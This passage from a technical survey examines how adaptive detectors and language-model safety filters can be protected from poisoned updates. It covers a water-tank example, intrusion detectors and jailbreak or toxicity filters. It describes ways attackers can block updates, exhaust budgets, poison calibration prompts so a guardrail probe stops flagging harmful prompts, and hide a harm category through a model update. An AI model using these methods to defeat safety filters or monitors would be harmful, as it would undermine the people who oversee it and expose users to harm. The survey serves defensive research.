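        # hold the data
        W = latest 24 hourly averages at least 48 hours old
        # check persistence
        unless all of W is at least 1 above b,
            or all of W is at least 1 below b: stop
        # check agreement
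        if fewer than 2 of 3 channels show the change: stop
        # build a candidate and test it on trusted data
        candidate = average of W
        if candidate fits 32 trusted readings no better than b:
            reject it, tell an operator, stop
        target = candidate

once a day, if there is a target:
    # apply the budget
    new = b moved towards target by at most 0.1
    if new is more than 0.5 from anchor:
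        ask an operator to verify b and move the anchor, stop
    # promote or roll back
    old = b, b = new
    if old fits fresh trusted readings better than new:
        b = anchor, target = none
    if b = target: target = none
```

The detector keeps raising alarms whether or not the gates let it learn. The procedure stores all readings, including those that raised alarms, so it can eventually adapt to a jump that keeps raising alarms. It ignores changes smaller than 1, so the baseline can stay out of date by up to that amount indefinitely.

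### A burst, a ramp and a real shift

Suppose an attacker adds 2 to the level sensor's readings for six hours. Most of these readings stay below the alarm limit, so the original moving baseline would learn from them and rise almost to 2 before the burst ended. The new procedure finds only 6 of the 24 hourly averages it needs, so the baseline stays at 0. If the burst lasted a full day, it would pass the persistence check but fail the agreement check, because only one of the three channels would show it.

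Suppose the attacker raises the readings by 0.05 a day. They reach 1 on day 20, and by day 23 the procedure has 24 hourly averages that are high enough and old enough, with a mean of about 1.03. If the attacker controls only the level sensor, the agreement check blocks the update.

If the attacker controls both level sensors, two channels agree and the candidate goes to the trusted test. The technician finds that the true level is still 0, so the test rejects the candidate. If the gauge readings also have a standard deviation of 1, random error would reverse this decision only about once in 500 tests.

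An attacker who can also falsify the technician's records gets past the test. The budget then lets the baseline rise by 0.1 a day until it reaches 0.5 on day 27. The baseline stays there unless an operator wrongly verifies it.

Finally, suppose the true level rises from 0 to 2 and stays there. The holding period and persistence check delay the first update until day 3. All three channels and the technician confirm the rise, but because of the daily cap, the baseline does not reach 2 until day 22. An operator must also verify the baseline at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and any delay in verifying it makes the update finish later.

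| Change | What stops or delays it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reads 2 too high for six hours | Persistence stops it | Stays at 0 |
| One sensor rises by 0.05 a day | Agreement stops it | Stays at 0 |
| Two sensors rise by 0.05 a day | The trusted test stops it | Stays at 0 |
| Two sensors rise and the trusted readings are false | The anchored budget limits it | Reaches 0.5 on day 27 |
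| The true level rises by 2 | Holding and persistence delay it by 3 days, the budget by 19 more | Reaches 2 on day 22 |

The original moving baseline would cover half of the real rise in under an hour. With the gates, the detector produces about 230 false alarms a day at first, compared with two a day before the change, and still produces about 33 a day when the baseline reaches 1. If the true level had fallen by 2 instead, the detector would have become less sensitive, because a reading would have to be 5 above the new normal to raise an alarm.

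The update budget causes most of this delay. A defender could let the baseline move faster once the technician confirms a change, but an attacker who can falsify the technician's records would also benefit.

Waiting for channels to agree may add little delay when a change is obvious. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), three drift detectors monitored the software behind a parking service, and all three had to agree before the system recommended retraining. After a software update, processor use went from a steady level of around 45% to swinging between zero and nearly full capacity. The three detectors agreed about 10 minutes later. Agreement could take longer for a subtler change, and this test had no attacker.

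### Why the failure probabilities do not multiply

Suppose a false change has a 10% chance of passing each of three gates: persistence, agreement and the trusted test. Multiplying these figures suggests that only one false change in 1,000 passes all three. The correct calculation is

P(all pass) = P(persistence) × P(agreement | persistence) × P(test | persistence and agreement),

where the vertical bar means "given".

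The separate rates can be multiplied only if the gates are independent, and gates can share a cause of failure just as channels can. Suppose one attacker in ten has taken over a database that holds both the sensor readings and the technician's records, and that this attacker passes every gate while the other nine fail every gate. Each gate then has a failure rate of 10%, and so does the whole procedure, but multiplying the rates for three gates would give 0.1%, which is a hundred times too low.

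A gate may also have no effect on a particular kind of attack. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) studies water plants that train a shared anomaly detector by sending model updates to a central server. Checks on those updates can catch a plant that tampers with an update, but most cannot detect a normal-looking update based on false sensor data. Checking the data against physical laws can catch false data but not tampered updates, so a defender needs both checks. An average failure rate over mixed attacks would not show how either check performs against a particular attacker.

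Repeated checks on overlapping data can also fail together without any attacker. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a monitor of forecasting errors. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 values used to score them. The monitor was guaranteed to keep the share of runs that ever raised a false alarm to at most 5%, or about 3 in 60.

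When each score used fresh data, 2 or 3 of 60 simulated runs raised a false alarm, compared with 58 or 59 when the scores used overlapping data. Scoring only every 96th forecast removed the overlap and restored the guarantee when the monitor knew the correct model. The guarantee did not cover a model that was still learning, although the wider spacing reduced its false alarms too. Daily checks of the water tank's month-long average would overlap in the same way, so a defender should not count thirty of them as separate tests.

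No published study appears to have tested corroboration, persistence and an update budget together on one online detector, so it is unknown how much each adds once the others are in place. Among the tests with an attacker, Ardic and Koyuncu's simulated radio network comes closest. It combines gates over time and across receivers but has no update budget. A study of network intrusion detectors includes a persistence rule, a limit on how often the detector may update and a test on trusted data, but no attacker.

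### Testing a new intrusion detector before deploying it

In that study, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues asked when a retrained detector should replace the current one. They used three public network traffic datasets: CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. Each artificial stream contained 100 windows of 128 network flows. The share of traffic from a new period or a new type of attack rose steadily from zero to 100% over the first 80 windows and then stayed there.

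A drift monitor raised an alarm when a window's score exceeded the 95th percentile for windows recorded before the drift. After three consecutive alarms, the system trained a new detector and decided whether to deploy it. It then waited at least ten windows before training another. This cooldown is an update budget that limits the number of updates but not their size.

The main comparison covered four policies:

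- Never update the original detector.
- Always deploy the new detector.
- Use a "point gate", which deploys the new detector if it does at least as well as the current one on 32 labelled flows.
- Use a "strict gate", which deploys it only if it does better on those flows.

Fernández-Barrios and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless flows passed. When both detectors had 2,000 training flows per class, always deploying the new one raised balanced accuracy by 9.4, 4.1 and 2.5 percentage points on the three collections. The point gate gave nearly the same gains (9.5, 4.1 and 2.7 points), and the strict gate gave slightly smaller ones (9.3, 3.8 and 2.3).

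Some identical flows had appeared in both the training and evaluation data. After the researchers separated them, the gains from always deploying fell to 7.1, 3.9 and 1.1 points, and the gates still added no clear average benefit.

The gates helped more when the new detector had less training data than the old one. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never updating. These streams had no drift, and random triggers started the updates.

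| Training flows per class and policy | CICIDS2017 | UNSW-NB15 | ToN-IoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, always deploy | −1.70 | −0.65 | −0.24 |
| 512, point gate | −0.73 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| 512, strict gate | −0.03 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| 2,000, always deploy | +0.19 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

With only 512 flows per class, the new detector was usually a poor replacement, and the strict gate prevented most of the harm. With 2,000 flows per class, there was almost no harm to prevent. Other defences that filter out much of the incoming data could therefore leave a new detector with too little to learn from. Good candidates would then be rare, and the trusted test would be most useful.

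Preprocessing also affected the results. In an earlier set-up, each new detector had to use the scaling and feature compression fitted to the original training data, and always deploying the new detector lowered balanced accuracy on drifting ToN-IoT streams by 4.95 points. When each new detector fitted its own preprocessing, the same policy raised balanced accuracy by 1.03 points. A defender who freezes preprocessing to protect it from poisoning could therefore make good updates look harmful.

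Across 250 triggers, the size of the drift score had almost no correlation with the benefit of replacing the detector. The current detector's recent accuracy predicted that benefit much better, with a correlation of about 0.7 in magnitude, and replacement helped more when recent accuracy was lower. These figures come from the set-up with frozen preprocessing.

### When a cautious gate blocks recovery

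Fernández-Barrios and colleagues also replayed recorded traffic in its original order. This test included a stricter gate that deployed a new detector only once there was enough statistical evidence that it was better. The table shows balanced accuracy without updates and the percentage-point gain from each policy.

| Recorded traffic | Never update | Always deploy | Point gate | Strict gate | Statistical gate |
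|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017, Wednesday then Friday | 51.8% | +35.3 | +27.6 | +28.8 | +0.9 |
| CICIDS2017, Thursday then Friday | 49.0% | +36.1 | +27.7 | +26.5 | +1.6 |
| UNSW-NB15, trained on first 20% | 82.9% | +8.4 | +9.9 | +11.1 | +10.8 |

On both Friday recordings, new kinds of attack left the original detector performing about as well as random guessing. The point and strict gates kept roughly three quarters of the gain from updating, while the statistical gate blocked almost all of it. On the UNSW-NB15 recording, where the original detector still worked fairly well, all three gates did better than always deploying updates.

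A trigger that rarely fires can be just as harmful. In the drifting streams, ADWIN, a standard drift detector, gained 0.7 points on CICIDS2017 and nothing on the other two collections when run at its default settings. It monitored only eight labelled flows per window and hardly ever started an update. Tuning it might help.

The trusted test also needs enough attacks in its sample. The main experiments used balanced samples, but attacks are usually rare in real traffic. When attacks made up 1% of the flows, about two thirds of the 32-flow samples contained none, and the gate no longer prevented harm. It still worked at 5%.

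The study assumes that the training data, the alarms and the trusted samples are free of tampering, and it does not present the gates as defences against poisoning. In an early test, the point gate still avoided harm when up to 40% of the labels in the trusted sample were wrong at random, but an attacker would choose which labels to change. The detectors were also far from ready for use. Under drift, they raised false alarms on about 27% to 31% of harmless flows in two of the three collections.

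### Skipping outliers in forecasting models

Two further studies from 2026 tested gates on models that keep learning, but these models forecast values rather than detect attacks. Both used a Kalman filter, which repeatedly compares its predictions with new data and adjusts itself. The filter corrected the forecasts of three large pre-trained models on five data streams, including weather and road traffic.

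Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, added a two-part gate to the filter. One part handled isolated outliers by shrinking or skipping unusually large errors before the filter learned from them. The other accumulated evidence of lasting change and, when that evidence passed a threshold, made the filter learn faster for 50 steps.

In one test, the researchers added large isolated spikes to 5% of the steps in the data the filter learned from. The table shows how much this increased the forecasting error, always measured against clean data. ETTh2 and ETTm1 are streams of measurements from electricity transformers.

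| Data stream | No gate | Shrink or skip outliers only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | +332% | +15% | +24% |
| Traffic | +373% | +11% | +35% |
| ETTm1 | +268% | +63% | +628% |

A gate that shrank or skipped outliers prevented most of the damage from spikes on three of the five streams. On the other two, spikes did little harm even without it. The component that responded to lasting change often made things worse because it reacted to changes that had not happened. It triggered at least once in all 135 runs on clean data, although its statistical guarantee would have allowed this in only about 7. On the weather stream, its response made one brief error 12 times larger.

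Neither part stopped sustained contamination. When Han and Qu shifted a continuous block of 5% of the steps, the error on ETTh2 and ETTm1 rose by between 7.8 and 19.3 times its clean value, and the gated filters often did worst. When they froze a block of readings at one value, the full gate's error rose by up to 14.2 times its clean value on the four streams other than weather, compared with at most 1.8 times for the filter without a gate.

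The full gate also made the filter slower to follow real changes. On artificial streams with sudden drifts, the filter took an average of 117 steps to recover without the gate and 140 with it. Its final error was roughly four times as high with the gate. A faulty setting may be one reason. The filter already forgot old data as fast as its settings allowed, so the drift response, which switched it to a fixed rate, made it forget more slowly.

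### A learner that hides change from its own monitor

Han and colleagues found another reason why sustained contamination is hard to detect. The filter adapted to a lasting change within 96 steps, after which its errors looked normal again, so a monitor tracking those errors had little time to detect the change.

The original forecasting model did not learn, so its errors stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level for at least 2,000 steps. A drift detector detected the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the original model, but in none when it monitored the adapted forecasts. It raised no alarms in 45 matching runs on clean data.

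A defender could apply this to an online detector by keeping a frozen copy at the anchor and monitoring that copy's errors as well. The frozen copy would also make large errors after a real change, so those errors can show that something has changed but not whether the detector should learn from it. Han and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used the signal to control updates. Holding the filter back protected it from contamination but slowed its response to real change.

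Capping the response to an alarm made runaway error much rarer. The full gate reset part of the filter's memory whenever it detected drift, and its error grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs. A capped version had no reset and could not restart its response while one was under way. Its error grew out of control in only 1 of 450 runs, but it still did badly when contamination was sustained.

Skipping outliers also discards some valid data. A simple version with a fixed cutoff should have altered or skipped about 0.1% of clean updates, but the actual median was 34%. The cutoff was based on a pattern of errors that the real data did not follow. In an online detector, a similar mistake could exclude much of the evidence of a real change.

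These experiments used random contamination, not an attacker who knew the gate. Many also gave the filter the correct answers right after each forecast, which no real system could do. With realistic delays, the filter's forecasts were worse than the uncorrected ones in 29 of 30 combinations of model, data stream and type of delay. Not updating at all would have been the best protection in those cases.

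### How attackers can block a needed update

In the water-tank example, an attacker who blocks an update can hide among the false alarms after a real rise, or send larger false readings unnoticed after a real fall.

**Interrupting persistence** takes very little access. Suppose the true level has risen to 2, and the attacker replaces 12 of the 60 readings in one hour with −4. That hour's average drops from 2 to 0.8, which is too close to the old baseline to count as a change. Low readings raise no alarm. If the attacker repeats this once every 24 hours, which requires controlling only 0.8% of the readings, the procedure never finds a full day of high averages and never updates the baseline.

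Using the median of each hour's 60 readings would force the attacker to replace about 25 of them. The defender could also accept 18 high hours out of 24, which would force the attacker to spoil seven hours a day but would also let shorter false changes pass. Qian and colleagues found a similar weakness in their alarm for new jailbreak methods.

**Keeping channels in disagreement** usually requires more access. If the attacker freezes the second level sensor and the flow meters at their old readings, only one of the three channels will show a real rise. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to tamper with any channel, because one drift detector can consistently miss the periodic changes that Hinder and colleagues describe while another detects them clearly.

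An attacker can **use up the update budget** most effectively when failed attempts count against it. In the procedure that Fernández-Barrios and colleagues tested, the ten-window cooldown starts even if the gate rejects the new detector. An attacker who causes three false drift alarms just before a real change can delay the next attempt by ten windows. If the attacker can also poison the training data so that each new detector fails its test, each failure adds another ten windows. Their statistical gate creates a similar opening because it blocks new candidates while an undecided one is waiting for more evidence. The researchers did not test either attack.

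Budgets on computing time and staff have the same weakness. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that false drift can make a system waste resources on needless retraining and may even paralyse it while it recovers. In the water-tank procedure, the technician must take 32 readings for every candidate that passes the persistence and agreement checks. An attacker who controls two sensors could keep the technician busy with false changes while a real one waits.

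A defender can reserve part of the budget for updates that an operator has approved, which keeps some capacity free for real changes. The defender can also start the cooldown only after a successful update, but this lets an attacker force more failed attempts and so increases the work of testing.

A deadline also helps. If the weekly average stays at least 1 away from the baseline but no update has passed, the procedure could send the technician to check the level. Spoiling one hour a day barely changes a weekly average, so an attacker who does this would delay the check by about a week instead of blocking the update for good. An attacker who freezes the level sensor would still go unnoticed, so the technician would also need to make some random visits.

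## Adaptive safety filters for language models

Companies that run chatbots and online forums use filters to block harmful prompts and posts. Anyone with an account can add text to such a filter's update stream.

An update usually starts when the operator or an automatic detector notices a new kind of attack. The operator then collects examples of it, or has a language model generate more. The examples may change the classifier, a memory of past attacks, or the threshold that separates blocked prompts from allowed ones. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that updates its memory with jailbreaks it finds on the web and with prompts it previously missed. The filter's average detection score reached 0.800 after 90 adversarial prompts. Because such a filter learns from the web, an outsider might influence it just by publishing a web page.

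### Learning from a single prompt

Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard from GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They trained it on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language and used 17,176 jailbreaks to teach it to recognise unfamiliar text.

AdaptiveGuard learns from any prompt whose distance from both the safe and the unsafe training prompts exceeds a threshold. It represents each prompt x as a list of numbers f(x) and calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class:

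d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)],

where c is "safe" or "unsafe", μ_c is the average for that class and Σ describes how the training prompts vary. The best threshold was the 99th percentile of the distances for training prompts.

In a test on 954 ordinary prompts and 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten methods, the detector found 95.5% of the jailbreaks. Of the prompts it flagged, 96.8% were jailbreaks.

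For each of ten jailbreak methods, the researchers set aside 50 jailbreaks for testing and let AdaptiveGuard learn from the rest, one at a time. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38), compared with a median of 4 for LlamaGuard. When a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten methods in turn, it blocked every test jailbreak from each method right after learning it.

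The F1 score on the 954 ordinary prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard. But 640 of those prompts were unsafe, so a filter that blocked all 954 would also score about 80%, if the score treats unsafe prompts as the class to detect. The filter could therefore have wrongly blocked many safe prompts and still scored 85%.

When Yang and colleagues let updates change all the parameters instead of a small added set, the filter blocked every test jailbreak, but its F1 score fell to 80%, about what it would score by blocking everything. Restricting what an update can change seems to have limited the side effects, but this test did not include an attacker.

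### If the examples are hostile

All the prompts used for updates were real jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged. In live use, it would also flag ordinary prompts. Its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 were a new jailbreak, the detector would flag about 36 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak. A filter that learned to block everything flagged would then learn mostly from wrong labels, even without an attacker.

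When a filter adapts quickly, each wrong label does more harm. If the filter learned false patterns as quickly as real ones, an attacker might need only a few accepted prompts to change it. Yang and colleagues did not test this, and some patterns take longer to learn. For example, jailbreaks in Base64 or Zulu took more updates than those that used a fixed template.

Hostile examples labelled "unsafe" could teach the filter to block harmless prompts in a similar style, while those labelled "safe" could teach it to let attacks through. The test could not reveal the first problem because its ordinary prompts did not share the jailbreaks' style. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can cause both kinds of error by poisoning a rapid-response loop, which retrains a jailbreak classifier soon after a new attack appears.

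If two prompts were enough to poison the filter, capping each source's share would not help much, and limiting the filter to one update a day would only spread the attack over two days. The filter would probably be better protected if it required similar examples from many separate sources and held them until someone had checked their labels.

### Waiting for a group of examples and a person

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower process that the Chinese company Sangfor uses. Sangfor's security team collects at least 30 examples of each new jailbreak technique from customer reports, internal tests, research papers and online forums.

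Software compares live prompts with the training data to find new kinds of harmful content, and groups the prompts that are unusually far from that data. Once a group has 30 prompts, the security team decides whether it shows a new harm, harmless drift or noise.

After the team confirms a threat, language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless examples use the same style as the attack, so the filter does not learn to treat the style itself as harmful.

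Sangfor trains each new version from the original base model on all the examples kept so far, so it can discard a bad version without affecting the next. However, any poison that remains in those examples would affect every later version. Sangfor deploys a new version only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 percentage points on any earlier one.

The 5-point allowance limits the drop in each round, not the total drop, so the score on an old threat could fall by 20 points over four rounds without breaking the rule. This did not happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report. The score on the first threat, prompts rewritten in classical Chinese, stayed between 95.2% and 96.7%.

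Most updates took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, and those that needed extra training took about 24. The earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These checks therefore caused a much shorter delay than the three weeks in the water-tank example. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without handing them back to the security team.

Ming and colleagues argue that human confirmation makes the process hard to poison, but they did not test this. One person could send 30 similar prompts, so the minimum group size offers little protection by itself. The security team would have to recognise that the group was hostile.

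Sangfor also compared its filter with AdaptiveGuard on six new threats. AdaptiveGuard never updated on two kinds of misinformation because the prompts' wording was too ordinary to trigger its detector. Its F1 scores on these were 18.8% and 70.1%, while Sangfor's filter scored about 99% on both after updating. On the other four threats, AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the examples. A filter that learns only from unusual wording can therefore become outdated when new harms use ordinary language.

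### Several monitors on one classifier

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses several monitors to decide when to update a filter for toxic posts. Each monitor compares a new batch of posts with an older reference batch. The table shows each monitor's value in two tests and whether it crossed its alarm threshold.

| What the monitor tracks | Source of evidence | Later Civil Comments posts | DynaHate posts |
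|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wording | Text | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Share of attacks on identity groups | Annotations | +0.033, alarm | Not available |
| Average severity of those attacks | Annotations | +0.031, alarm | Not available |
| Classifier's uncertainty | Classifier | +0.007 | +0.219, alarm |
| Average predicted toxicity | Classifier | −0.001 | +0.141, alarm |
| Share of posts predicted toxic | Classifier | −0.001 | +0.165, alarm |
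| Toxic posts missed, as a share of all posts | Classifier and true labels | +0.012, alarm | +0.131, alarm |

Monitoring only the overall wording would have missed the shifts in both Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, and DynaHate, a collection of hate speech written to be hard to classify. The change in Civil Comments was concentrated in attacks on identity groups. On DynaHate, four monitors raised an alarm.

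Those four alarms all depend on the same classifier's output for the same posts, so they are not independent evidence. The two identity monitors also share their annotations. An attacker who changed one batch could therefore affect several monitors at once.

DriftGuard needs only one alarm to start an update, which is the loosest k-of-n rule. Both test sets contained real shifts, so the results do not show how often the monitors would start an update when no shift had occurred.

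Each update uses 800 examples, chosen from four groups:

- 35% are toxic posts that the classifier considers harmless.
- 25% are attacks on identity groups that it is likely to miss.
- 25% are harmless posts that it considers toxic.
- 15% are posts about which it is uncertain.

The updates raised the share of toxic posts detected from 84.5% to 87.8% on Civil Comments and from 71.1% to 85.2% on DynaHate. The published figures imply that the share of harmless posts wrongly flagged also rose on DynaHate, from about 63% to 71%, but stayed at about 21% on Civil Comments.

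Updating on 800 randomly chosen posts, half toxic and half harmless, gave detection rates of 85.0% and 81.7%. Xin and colleagues report using the same test sets for both updates, but the Civil Comments figures imply that half of the test posts were toxic for the selective update and only a third for the random one. The DynaHate figures have a similar mismatch, so the comparison is weak evidence that choosing difficult examples works better.

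Choosing difficult examples could also make poisoning easier. A harmless post with a false "toxic" label would look like a toxic post that the classifier had missed, so DriftGuard would give it priority. The rule that Collinge and colleagues tested instead rejects samples whose labels strongly contradict the model. An operator who uses DriftGuard's selection would therefore need to check the labels of the chosen examples before training on them.

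The 800-example limit is an update budget, but it does not restrict how often the filter updates or how many examples one source can supply. Xin and colleagues did not test the system against poisoning. The DynaHate posts were hard to classify but had correct labels, so those posts tested the filter's response to evasive language.

### Re-setting a threshold on stored prompts

Some filters read the internal activity of the language model they protect. A guardrail probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity to score each prompt and flags prompts whose score reaches a threshold. If the company updates the language model but not the probe, the scores can shift.

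In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested frozen guardrail probes in 18 combinations of model update and data set. Each threshold originally flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, this rate at least doubled in ten combinations and at least halved in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the combination where the rate at least halved, the share of harmful prompts detected dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%.

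AUROC, a common accuracy measure, hardly changed in any of them. It measures how often a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one. If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the scores and therefore AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold.

An operator can correct the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that flags 1% of them. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine combinations tested. The method controls only false positives, so the share of harmful prompts detected varied from 35% to 72%.

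The stored prompts are also an update stream, even though only the threshold changes. When Shire and Kim poisoned 1% of the 1,000 prompts, the filter flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine combinations. With 0.5% poisoned, detection fell by at least 10 percentage points in four of them. A 1% threshold on 1,000 prompts depends on roughly the ten highest scores, so a few poisoned prompts can have a large effect.

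Monitoring false positives would not reveal this failure, because the poisoned threshold was also too high to flag harmless prompts. An operator might even mistake the drop in false positives for an improvement. A cap on how far the threshold can move might limit the damage, but it could also prevent the large corrections that some model updates require. Shire and Kim did not test such a cap.

They also tried setting the threshold from live traffic, so that it kept the same rank among the scores as before. This worked when harmful prompts made up 1% of the traffic both before and after the update. When their share rose to 5%, the filter detected only 21% to 32% of them, even without poisoning. A real wave of attacks could therefore make the filter less strict.

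### A trusted check for each kind of harm

Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controls the update to the language model and uses it to hide one category of harmful prompts from the probe. They first tried two checks that need no new labels. One looked for a sharp drop in AUROC, and the other estimated the false-positive rate from the stored harmless prompts.

For one of three target categories, the attack passed both checks in three of five runs, even though detection of that category had fallen by at least 10 percentage points. One check measured combined performance across all categories and the other used only harmless prompts, so both could miss a failure confined to one category.

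A further check compared how many labelled harmful prompts the probe detected before and after the update. It used between 47 and 99 prompts from each category, kept separate from those used in the attack and the main tests. It raised an alarm in all three of those runs and gave no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, although the researchers had set its threshold so that it would give none.

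This supports using a trusted test set as a second channel, as long as it tests each important kind of harm separately. The operator should also let that channel block an update by itself, because under a two-of-three rule the attack would have passed, since only one of the three checks caught it.

Shire and Kim added the labelled check after seeing the attack's results, and no attacker tried to evade it. It protects only the categories it covers, and only while its prompts stay secret. A test set of known harms would also miss new harms like those Sangfor looks for in live traffic.

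### Which defences researchers have tested on these filters

Corroboration has the most direct evidence, but Shire and Kim's labelled check served as an alarm after a model update and did not control what the probe learned. Sangfor uses human confirmation and a deployment test as update rules, but there is no published test of these rules against poisoning. Requiring k of n independent channels to agree before a language-model filter updates still seems to be only a proposal.

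The main evidence for persistence rules comes from the Persist-3 jailbreak detector, which raises alarms but does not learn from the prompts it monitors. Sangfor requires at least 30 examples but sets no minimum time, so all 30 could arrive within minutes. No published study appears to have tested requiring a pattern to persist for a minimum time before an adaptive safety filter may learn it.

Several of these filters have an **update budget**. AdaptiveGuard limits which parameters an update can change, DriftGuard limits the number of examples, and Sangfor limits how far performance on old threats may fall. Their developers used these limits to control cost or forgetting, and none measured how much poisoning the limits would stop.
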